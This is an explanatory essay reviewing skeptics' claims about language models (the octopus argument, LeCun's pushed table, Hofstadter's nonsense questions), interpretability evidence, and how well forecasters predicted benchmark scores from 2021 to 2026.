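Vitor lost a three-year bet about five specific prompts. The loss counts against his larger claim, that "truly solving" the problem needs general intelligence, only to the extent that those prompts represent the problem. They represent the part that people complained about in 2022, such as lipstick on the wrong face, and GPT-4o handled that part without being able to do everything people can do. Reliably composing any scene a person could describe is a much larger task, and neither the bet nor Marcus's examples measured how much of it GPT-4o could do.

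Alexander's original forecast also did badly, since he expected to wait a few months and, by his own marking, it took about two and a half years. The bet also allowed any method, so its outcome can't show that making the models bigger was enough. One reader thought the improvement came from a new design that handles text and pictures in a single model, rather than having a language model write prompts for a separate image generator.

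Marcus ended his reply by predicting that clear counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This forecast needs precise terms as much as the first bet did. A generator that draws hard scenes correctly half the time would almost certainly pass if allowed ten attempts per prompt, but about half its pictures would still be counterexamples, so both men could claim to have been right. To decide who was right, someone would have to write new prompts with a fixed number of objects and relations, ask for one picture of each, and count how many are correct.

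## The claim that text alone cannot teach meaning

Vitor took his bet about pictures, which he lost, because he thought these programs had no internal model of the world. Two years earlier, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) had supported a similar suspicion with a general argument that a program trained only on text cannot learn what the text means (Bender and Koller, 2020). Emily Bender is the linguist who objects to the word "denialism", and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University.

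### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as the relation between a form and the communicative intent a speaker uses it to convey, and understanding as working out that intent from the form. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants an actual window opened, so the intent concerns something outside language.

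Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A language model learns only to predict strings, so its training data contain only form.
2. Meaning connects form with something outside language.
3. Data that show only the form do not carry enough information to learn that connection.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.
5. What people say depends on the world around them, so a system without meaning will eventually give itself away.

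In the fifth step, Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", whether or not passing such a test would make it intelligent. Test scores don't bear directly on the first four steps.

Bender and Koller illustrate this claim with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages, and A may well accept it. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to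 make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what the words refer to. Bender and Koller argue that A's earlier satisfaction doesn't show that the octopus understood her, since she supplied the meaning of its replies herself.

Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 a story in which a man chased by a bear, with only sticks to defend himself, asks a survivalist for advice. In five attempts, the model's suggestions included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, placing the sticks over his head so that his heart would stop, and strapping them to his chest. When they had it continue "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number at all. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

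The prediction about arithmetic had failed before the conference took place. In May 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3, after a few worked examples, got all the two-digit additions in their test right and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. The original GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so it was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

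Bender and Koller chose arithmetic as an example of an external world that a reader must connect with the words. This weakens the objection a defender could make, that text is full of arithmetic and that sums are not much like physical objects such as coconuts. They also argued that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with A, but a program that adds numbers it has never seen added is doing more than recalling replies.

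The bear example is a weaker test of later models because they were trained on text that includes survival guides explaining what to do about bears, whereas the octopus had read only two people's messages. Bender and Koller answer that their principle holds regardless of the amount of text, but the amount makes a large difference to whether a system fails the test as they predicted.

Bender and Koller also proposed a harder test, predicting that a model that had read all the Java code on the website GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, would be unable to work out what a program does when it runs. In *CRUXEval* (2024), Alex Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of short functions in another language, Python, 81 per cent of the time when it reasoned step by step. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because many programs appear on the web alongside their results.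 They had already accepted that the tests programmers include in their code would give a learner "partial grounding", though they thought the developer would have to equip the learner to recognise those tests. That concession limits their argument, because if such pairs count as grounding, ordinary text contains a good deal of it, and few real models have ever learned from pure form.

Readers disagree about whether the octopus's behaviour was ever essential to the argument. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the paper to claim that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus. *To Dissect an Octopus* calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic", so a model that advises A well would not refute the thesis. The paper supports both readings. Bender and Koller also considered what would follow if programs learned to translate accurately from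 separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. They granted that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggested inferring that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Most people who watched Deep Blue drew the same conclusion about playing chess well. That inference preserves the thesis about meaning, but makes good translation, arithmetic and advice about bears irrelevant to it.

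### LeCun's object on a table

Yann LeCun's objection to text is different, because he accepts learning by prediction. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that intelligence may be "just statistics" of a particular kind, and that training machines to fill in missing words or video was the best approach available. But he thought text was the wrong material to learn from. Everyone knows, he said, that if he pushes a table, an object on it will move too, but he believed that no text in the world explains this. He said that a machine trained on text, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", would never learn it.

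LeCun's remark contains a factual claim about the world's texts, a prediction about behaviour, and a thesis that intelligence needs a richer source than language. The factual claim was doubtful even then. Physics textbooks routinely include problems about a box on the back of an accelerating truck, and novels describe drinks spilling when somebody bumps a table. A model can combine such passages even if none describes his exact example. Like Bar-Hillel and Karpathy, LeCun underestimated how much everyday knowledge people write down without meaning to.

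In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cited the remark as a failed prediction because, a year later, GPT-4 could easily reason about such situations. He was probably right, but he gave no error rates, and by then the answer was on the web in transcripts of the interview.

A puzzle that LeCun posted in 2023 is a better test. Seven gears form a closed ring, each meshed with its two neighbours, and someone tries to turn one. Nothing moves, because neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions and seven is an odd number. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa reported that GPT-4 solved the puzzle after he told it to think step by step and warned it that the questioner was LeCun, who doubted the powers of AI. Because the prompt hinted that the question was hard, the result shows that the model could find the answer but not that it usually would.

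LeCun's later examples involve physical skills. In a 2024 conversation excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he asked why AI systems cannot learn to drive in 20 hours, like a 17-year-old, or to clear the dinner table, like a ten-year-old. He had already used the driving example in 2022, which suggests he was not retreating from the question about the table. The pushed table was a bad illustration of his long-standing claim that people learn how the world works mostly by observing it.

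He also compares what a child sees with the text used to train a large language model, in a calculation that Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye sends the brain about a million bytes a second, so the two eyes have delivered roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much data as the model's training text, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read.

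The figures are plausible, but they do not show that text contains too little information. In 2022 LeCun called the information in text "tiny" compared with what people need to know, yet by these figures text and vision supply similar amounts. Raw bytes are also a poor measure of information, because most of what an eye sees has not changed since a moment earlier. And children who are born blind receive none of this visual data but still learn to reason about tables. LeCun replies in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that they use touch. That is consistent with the view that people need some contact with the physical world, but it does not support the argument from the number of bytes.

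By 2026 LeCun had left Meta to found a company that builds world models, programs that learn to predict what will happen in an environment, including the effects of their own actions. He is still enthusiastic about neural networks. In Manyika and LeCun (2026), an interview in the journal *Daedalus*, he recalls how he and two colleagues rebranded them as "deep learning" and how quickly industry adopted them. But in September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not consider large language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. That claim is about method and has no date, and a model's correct answer about a table is little evidence against it.

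### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Douglas Hofstadter, who had warned in 2011 that programs would beat the Winograd test without understanding, looked for questions that no text could answer. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* lists nine that he and a colleague put to GPT-3 in 2022. The model answered that the record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, that the Golden Gate Bridge had crossed Egypt for the second time in October 2016, and that a violin breaks into four parts when a jelly bean lands on it.

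Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", by which he meant that GPT-3 was unaware that it had no idea what it was saying. He concluded that there were no concepts behind its prose. He was much more cautious in his prediction, allowing that networks which also see, hear and act might eventually recognise absurd questions. He did not say that a text-only model never would, though the contrast suggests that he doubted it.

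GPT-3 could recognise some of them when told that nonsense was a possible answer. Slides on the National Academies website show an experiment by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who began his prompt by stating that the program would reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions. GPT-3 then gave that reply to the questions about the Channel and the bridge. A LessWrong post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, made the same point using the reply "yo be real".

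New questions gave mixed results. When one commenter on the post asked 14 of them, GPT-3 rejected a nonsense question about the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa, but also two sensible ones about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents and the size of a 19th-century writer's childhood home. It seemed to treat questions it couldn't answer as nonsense. A second commenter used other settings and got more sensible answers, but GPT-3 now replied "be real" when he asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla. Human marking was unreliable too, as he accepted GPT-3's answer that ginkgo cells have 40 chromosomes when they have 24.

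Another commenter raised a good objection to the whole method, which is that the warning makes Hofstadter's test much easier. Nonsense questions are rare, so a reader with no warning might put the chance that the next question is nonsense at one in 10,000. The warning might raise this to one in three. To become 80 per cent sure that a question is nonsense, the unwarned reader needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. The warned reader needs evidence only eight times as likely. A program could reach a ratio of eight using crude clues, such as "Egypt" being an unusual object for the verb "transport". On these guesses, the warning cuts the required ratio by a factor of about 5,000.

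The objection does not apply to ChatGPT, which appeared about half a year after his article. According to the same discussion, it handled Hofstadter's questions without any warning. That is a report about one run, and ChatGPT had been trained on human ratings as well as text, but Hofstadter's examples stopped being evidence about the best available models within months. (One was a poor example anyway. A commenter pointed out that a man did walk across the Channel, through the tunnel, in about 11 hours.)

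In 2023 Hofstadter publicly changed his mind. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* quotes an interview in which he is astonished that anything like deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. (Commenters noted that a language model does have a loop of sorts, since each word it writes becomes part of its next input.) He now found the human mind less mysterious than he had when he wrote his books, and he called the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people "terrifying".

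Hofstadter was already afraid in 2014, when he told Google engineers that he was terrified, according to a passage from Melanie Mitchell's 2019 book quoted in a comment on the post. He also admitted then that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had speculated that only a program with general intelligence would ever beat every human player. Vitor later made the same kind of assumption about composing pictures. In 2023 Hofstadter gave up a belief about which machines could think and how soon. His surprise is good evidence that he had underestimated the method, but it cannot establish that GPT-4 has concepts.

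### Can words have meaning without contact with the world?

Several philosophers and scientists reject Bender and Koller's third step, that text carries too little information about meaning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) argues that their definition decides the question in advance, because it ties understanding to intents that a system trained only on form never receives. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that "understanding" has more than one meaning. On its account, text is enough if the word means knowing how language is structured, but a learner also needs motor skills if it includes being able to act on instructions.

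In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that much of a concept's meaning comes from how it relates to other concepts. People understand "unicorn", although nobody has met one, because they know how it is connected with horses, horns and fairy tales. A model trained on text could learn many such connections. On this theory, researchers can't tell whether a model grasps meanings just by knowing what it was trained on, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

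One difficulty is that the relations among terms can leave open what the terms refer to. A learner who has never seen a body could learn from text that left is the opposite of right, that most people write with the right hand and that the heart is slightly to the left, and still not know which direction "left" names. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this example, since they claim only that models capture important aspects of meaning. Bender and Koller would answer that they were writing about the aspect that is missing here.

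*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) draws on a philosophical tradition in which a word's reference depends on its history and on the community that uses it, as well as on what the speaker knows. Hilary Putnam's example was that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet he still meant elms by "elm" because other speakers could tell them apart. A model's words come from people who were talking about real things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer to those things too. On this view, the octopus refers to coconuts when it sends the word "coconut".

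It still couldn't pick one out of a pile, and A would still get no help with the bear. The words in a printed book also refer to things, though the book doesn't understand them. The argument counters the claim that a model's words are about nothing, but it doesn't settle whether the model understands them.

### Looking inside the models

Some evidence about internal states comes from a board game. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in Othello, which two players play with discs on 64 squares. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but nearly all the moves it proposed were legal. The researchers also trained a small separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe was wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

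A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal numbers to represent a board with one disc flipped. The model then proposed moves that fit the altered board, even when no real game could have produced it. This is strong evidence that the model was using a representation of the board to choose moves. However, a conversation can't completely determine the state of an island the way a list of moves determines an Othello position.

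Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied similar methods to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that the model formed an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found features that respond to familiar names and suppress the model's default tendency to decline to answer. The model therefore had some internal signal of whether it had information about a subject, which Hofstadter thought GPT-3 lacked. This signal could misfire, causing the model to give a made-up answer.

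Other studies found less orderly representations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on directions from New York taxi rides. The models almost always gave valid routes, but the street map implied by their answers included impossible streets, and they handled detours badly. A program can answer ordinary questions well even when its model of the domain is badly wrong in places, as Marcus's complaint about reliability would suggest.

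*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) responds directly to the octopus thought experiment. It reports that text-only and vision-only models have internal representations so similar in structure that a simple linear transformation largely converts one into the other, and argues that text therefore contains implicit grounding. One would expect this similarity if both kinds of model had learned how things in the world resemble each other. But researchers normally fit such a transformation using matched examples, such as the word "dog" and a photograph of a dog, and the octopus has none. If they could match the two structures without such examples, the result would count against another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a model gets English text and photographs, with nothing linking the two, and then has to answer questions about a picture.

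Bender and Koller had answered such findings in advance by accepting that neural networks represent some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar. They denied that these representations are meanings, because nothing interprets them as being about the world. The Othello board and the Texas representation make it harder to say that models only track which words occur together. Whether these representations are about Othello or Texas depends on which theory of meaning is right, and experiments with probes cannot settle that.

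### Systems that learn from more than text

Most of today's leading systems also learn from images, human ratings and trial and error. Their good answers are therefore weak evidence against the claim that text alone cannot teach meaning, as LeCun, like Bender and Koller, can fairly point out. The best counterexamples are still older models such as the original GPT-3, which learned to add from text alone.

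The same point limits what the 2020 argument can show about current systems. Bender and Koller wrote that a model can conceivably learn meaning from photographs or records of successful conversations, to the extent that these represent what people intend. Bender's later slides on generative AI still include a section on why language models don't "understand", based on the distinction between form and meaning. To apply that conclusion to a chatbot that has also learned from pictures and ratings, one would have to argue that this additional training conveys too little about intent. People who rate one answer above another are usually judging which better serves the purpose of the question, so their ratings contain information about what the questioner intended.

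## Probability forecasts for mathematics and knowledge tests, 2021 to 2026

Bender and Koller predicted in 2020 that language models would fail at simple sums, but they gave no date or level of confidence. In 2021 forecasters began to predict scores on much harder mathematics. They named the test, set a deadline and gave a probability for each range of scores, so anyone can mark their forecasts, and there is little room to reinterpret them afterwards. This makes them the clearest evidence on whether people who follow AI expect too little of it.

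### MATH and MMLU

Most of these forecasts are about two benchmarks. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, which contains 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects, rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. A model has to produce a final answer, such as 2/3, rather than choose from a list, so guessing adds almost nothing to its score. A program compares only the final answer with the correct one, so a model can get full marks despite bad reasoning. In August 2021 the best score was 6.9 per cent.

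The other benchmark, MMLU, was introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law, computer science and American history. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Most models of the time did little better than that, but the largest GPT-3 model beat guessing by almost 20 points, which puts its score a little under 45 per cent. The models' scores were uneven across subjects and still close to guessing on law and morality, and their confidence often failed to indicate when they were wrong.

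### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2022

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had helped create both tests. In August 2021 he commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters win money for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score that any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of recognising what happens in short videos, and a robustness test in which a program labels small pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes.

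| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, described progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted". The results on both MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the result. The forecasters were nearly right about videos and overestimated progress on robustness.

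The miss on MATH looks so large partly because Google happened to publish the 50.3 per cent result on the day of the deadline. The result came from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on mathematical text. A day earlier the record was about 7 per cent, and the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high. The longer-range comparisons don't depend on that timing. The contestants' central forecast for June 2025 was 52 per cent, and Minerva came within two points of that three years early. For June 2023 they had forecast 21 per cent, and the record by then was 69.6 per cent.

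In 2021, Steinhardt thought even 52 per cent by 2025 was surprisingly high, as did Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who published his own predictions for the contest. When Steinhardt's group first released MATH, someone told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the contestants, but he had no recorded forecasts from them to check this.

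The contest had weaknesses that might explain the result. Each benchmark had only $5,000 in prizes, or about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's form also limited how widely contestants could spread their probabilities, so some had to appear more certain than they were. Lifland thought there was a 40 per cent chance that a freer form would have brought the MMLU result inside his interval. But he was 90 per cent sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile, the score he gave only a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded.

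Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. They used a tool without Hypermind's limits. Minerva's score in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, meaning that they saw only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026. Neither low pay nor the limits of Hypermind's form can explain why their forecast was so low.

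A reader of the results suggested that forecasters who had looked up a few earlier tests would have given a jump on MATH a much higher probability, but admitted to having thought of this only afterwards. When a test is new and few teams have tried it, the first scores are weak evidence of how hard it is. On LAMBADA, an earlier test in which a program supplies the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year.

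### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts, with his reasons, of the best scores on MATH and MMLU in June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt 2023) compares these forecasts with the results. The best score on MATH was 69.6 per cent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best on MMLU was 86.4 per cent, at the 66th. Both results were well within his range, though he had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had expected a little more progress than he had, and he judged its forecasts slightly better than his own.

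Hypermind's contestants did worst, although they had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's forecasts. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 per cent. Steinhardt had publicly called this too low, because he estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2 per cent. The actual result was far outside their forecast distribution. They did better on MATH, where their fairly narrow forecast contained the result.

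As Steinhardt acknowledged, two results can't show that he was well calibrated. Both fell in the middle half of his distributions. If the two were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see that only one time in four, and someone whose distributions were too wide would see it more often.

Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and guessed how many points each would add. The new record came from OpenAI researchers who had trained GPT-4 further on mathematics. He estimated that GPT-4's size contributed 5 points of the gain, a better balance between size and training data 4, and the larger amount of data 2. He attributed another 8 points to training on step-by-step solutions that the model had written itself, and subtracted 1 because GPT-4 had received less additional mathematical text than Minerva. These are guesses, because OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4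 secret.

He rated his reasoning "good but not great". He had named most of the right causes and roughly the right amounts, but had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data and that a new model can be worse than an old one in some respects. He had correctly expected the gains on MMLU to come from generally better language models rather than special preparation for the test. GPT-4 set that record with five worked examples in its prompt.

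Scores also depended on what the rules allowed. One technique in the OpenAI paper would have added about 10 points on MATH, but it used training data that the question did not allow. Soon after the deadline, another team reported 84.3 per cent with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Readers disagreed about whether this should count. One argued that school competitions ban calculators for good reason, since a program can try a thousand possible answers until one works. A forecast of the best score on MATH could therefore be off by nearly 15 points, depending on whether such tools were allowed.

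Some of the progress that surprised the public had already happened inside AI companies. One forecaster wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it. Outsiders who extrapolate from published results start from out-of-date figures, so they probably underestimate progress when it is fast.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, who are generalists whose earlier forecasts had scored well. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled.

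One of the AI questions was about *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a multiple-choice reading test on passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The test's writers had read each passage in full, and people working under strict time limits could answer only half of the questions, so skimming was not enough. The models of 2021 got 55.4 per cent right, and people got 93.5 per cent. Of all the tests in these forecasts, QuALITY is the closest to the invented short-story exam that Anna, Ben and Carla disagreed about.

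The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

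AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On this question the superforecasters' log score is −ln(0.023), or 3.77, and the experts' is −ln(0.086), or 2.45. The experts' score is lower, and so better, by 1.32, the natural logarithm of the ratio in the last column. On MATH it is better by 0.83. But even the experts gave each of the four outcomes less than an even chance.

The experts may have forecast MATH better partly because they were more likely to know about Minerva's result, which appeared just as the tournament was starting. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55 per cent in the first stage, barely above the score that Minerva had already reached. He suggests that some of them had missed the result or run out of time. They later raised their forecasts but were still less accurate than the experts.

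The experts were also overconfident about how high the score could go. Their median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80 per cent, almost the same as Steinhardt's, but their 95th percentile was a score of 95 per cent and his was 97.5. Each forecast implied a 5 per cent chance of a higher score. In August 2023 Metaculus put the chance of exceeding the experts' limit at about 15 per cent and Steinhardt's at 7 per cent. Steinhardt thought the difference came from practice, since beginners usually make forecast intervals too narrow.

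The experts did no better than the superforecasters across the whole tournament, and the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical on questions in the experts' own fields. In climate technology both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 for the superforecasters and an actual price of $7.50. Experts may be more optimistic about their own technology, which would make their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast but less so when it is slow. The AI questions alone are not enough to distinguish such optimism from better knowledge of AI.

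*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from these results that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The evidence for improvement is weak because Steinhardt's impression of the experts in the first year came from informal conversations, whereas in the second year he had formal forecasts from different people, who had entered a tournament with some money at stake. He suggested that their extra effort, and a tendency for better-informed experts to volunteer, might explain the change.

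### Four outcomes with one cause

Multiplying the four probabilities in the table gives the chance of all four outcomes only if they are independent. On that assumption, the chance would be about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 on the experts', and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

But the outcomes are not independent, because a better language model tends to do better at mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In June 2023 GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a specially trained version of it held the record on MATH. In the extreme case, where a single cause determines all four outcomes, the chance of all four happening equals the smallest of the four probabilities. That is 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for the experts, so the results favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

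A hypothetical forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI progress will be fast. If it is fast, each of four results has an 80 per cent chance, and if it is slow, each has a 2 per cent chance. Her probability for any one result is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 9.8 per cent, close to the superforecasters' average of 9.7 per cent. Her probability for all four is about 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or 4 per cent. Multiplying the four 9.8 per cent probabilities together, as if the results were independent, would give about one in 11,000.

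After the first result, her probability for the second rises from 10 to 66 per cent, because she now thinks progress is probably fast. The later results add little, since she already expects them. If she made a mistake, it was giving fast progress only a 10 per cent chance, and the four results together amount to roughly one test of that belief. Of the four outcomes in the tournament, the Olympiad medal is probably the least dependent on the others. It came two years after GPT-4, from systems whose makers had added a good deal of training by trial and error.

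The same caution applies to Steinhardt's first year, when two of the four results fell outside the 90 per cent intervals. For a calibrated forecaster, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time if the benchmarks were independent, and could happen up to 20 per cent of the time if they were not. The stronger evidence is that forecasters kept underestimating progress in later years, even after seeing the earlier surprises.

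### Would a straight line have done better?

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

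These comparisons cover all the settled questions, not just those about AI. Many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours both rules. A no-change rule would have been very inaccurate on MATH, where the score rose tenfold in two years.

A trend line would have predicted the June 2023 MMLU score better than Hypermind's median forecast from July 2022. GPT-3 scored just under 45 per cent in September 2020, and the best model scored 67.5 per cent in June 2022, a gain of about 13 points a year. Continuing that line gives 81 per cent for June 2023. The actual result was 86.4 per cent, so the line would have been less than 6 points too low, while Hypermind's median was 14 points too low.

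Extending a trend line is much less useful for MATH. In 2021 there were too few results to draw one. By July 2022 the best score had risen by 43 points in ten months, and at that pace it would have passed 100 per cent by June 2023. A forecaster can't tell from the line whether a jump like Minerva's is the start of a trend or a single step, and has to judge that separately. Steinhardt did well in the second year by estimating what particular improvements would add.

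### Forecasts for 2025

Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 review of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The clear underestimates came later, and forecasters may have corrected for them since.

The best evidence for 2025 comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The research organisation Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with what happened.

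| Benchmark | Score given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple chores on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

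These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. Two were almost exact and one was too high. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but a later correction to the result widened the gap to nearly 13 points. The forecasts clearly failed on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI concluded from some respondents' explanations that they had not extrapolated the existing trend and had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

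The organisers also gave respondents an outdated starting figure for Cybench, a record of 35 per cent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that an American government institute had already measured 45. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45 would have given 72 per cent, still 10 points too low, so the wrong figure could account for about half the miss.

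The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath also needs a caveat, because OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which scored 24 per cent, while the survey was open (30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025). Among respondents who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 had already reached in 2024. Later answers were much higher and raised the overall median to 40 per cent. The earlier respondents had underestimated progress, as Hypermind's contestants had on MATH.

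The respondents were also unusual, since the organisers had recruited them mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their success shows that people who expect fast progress can forecast benchmarks quite well when progress is fast, but not that forecasters in general have improved. Surprisingly, respondents who expected machines to reach that level later did no worse on the survey than those who expected it sooner.

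On questions other than the benchmarks, the forecasters' estimates were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. Part of the revenue error came from another outdated baseline, but even tripling the correct baseline of $6.4 billion would have given only about $19 billion.

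### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a more representative group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. In late 2025 the institute asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

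The forecast for 2026 was certainly too low, since the institute says the question will now resolve at 33 per cent or more. It is less clear how much this shows about ability. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with that score could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 58 per cent. The reader added that four earlier models had solved one problem each, three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before. With so few problems and so many models trying them, the best score will also include some luck.

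The panel's next near-term forecast was for the length of software task that a model can complete with 80 per cent success, measured by how long the task takes a human. The research group METR put this at 1.5 hours in April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. This was still below the year-end forecasts, but nearly all the increase that the experts had expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

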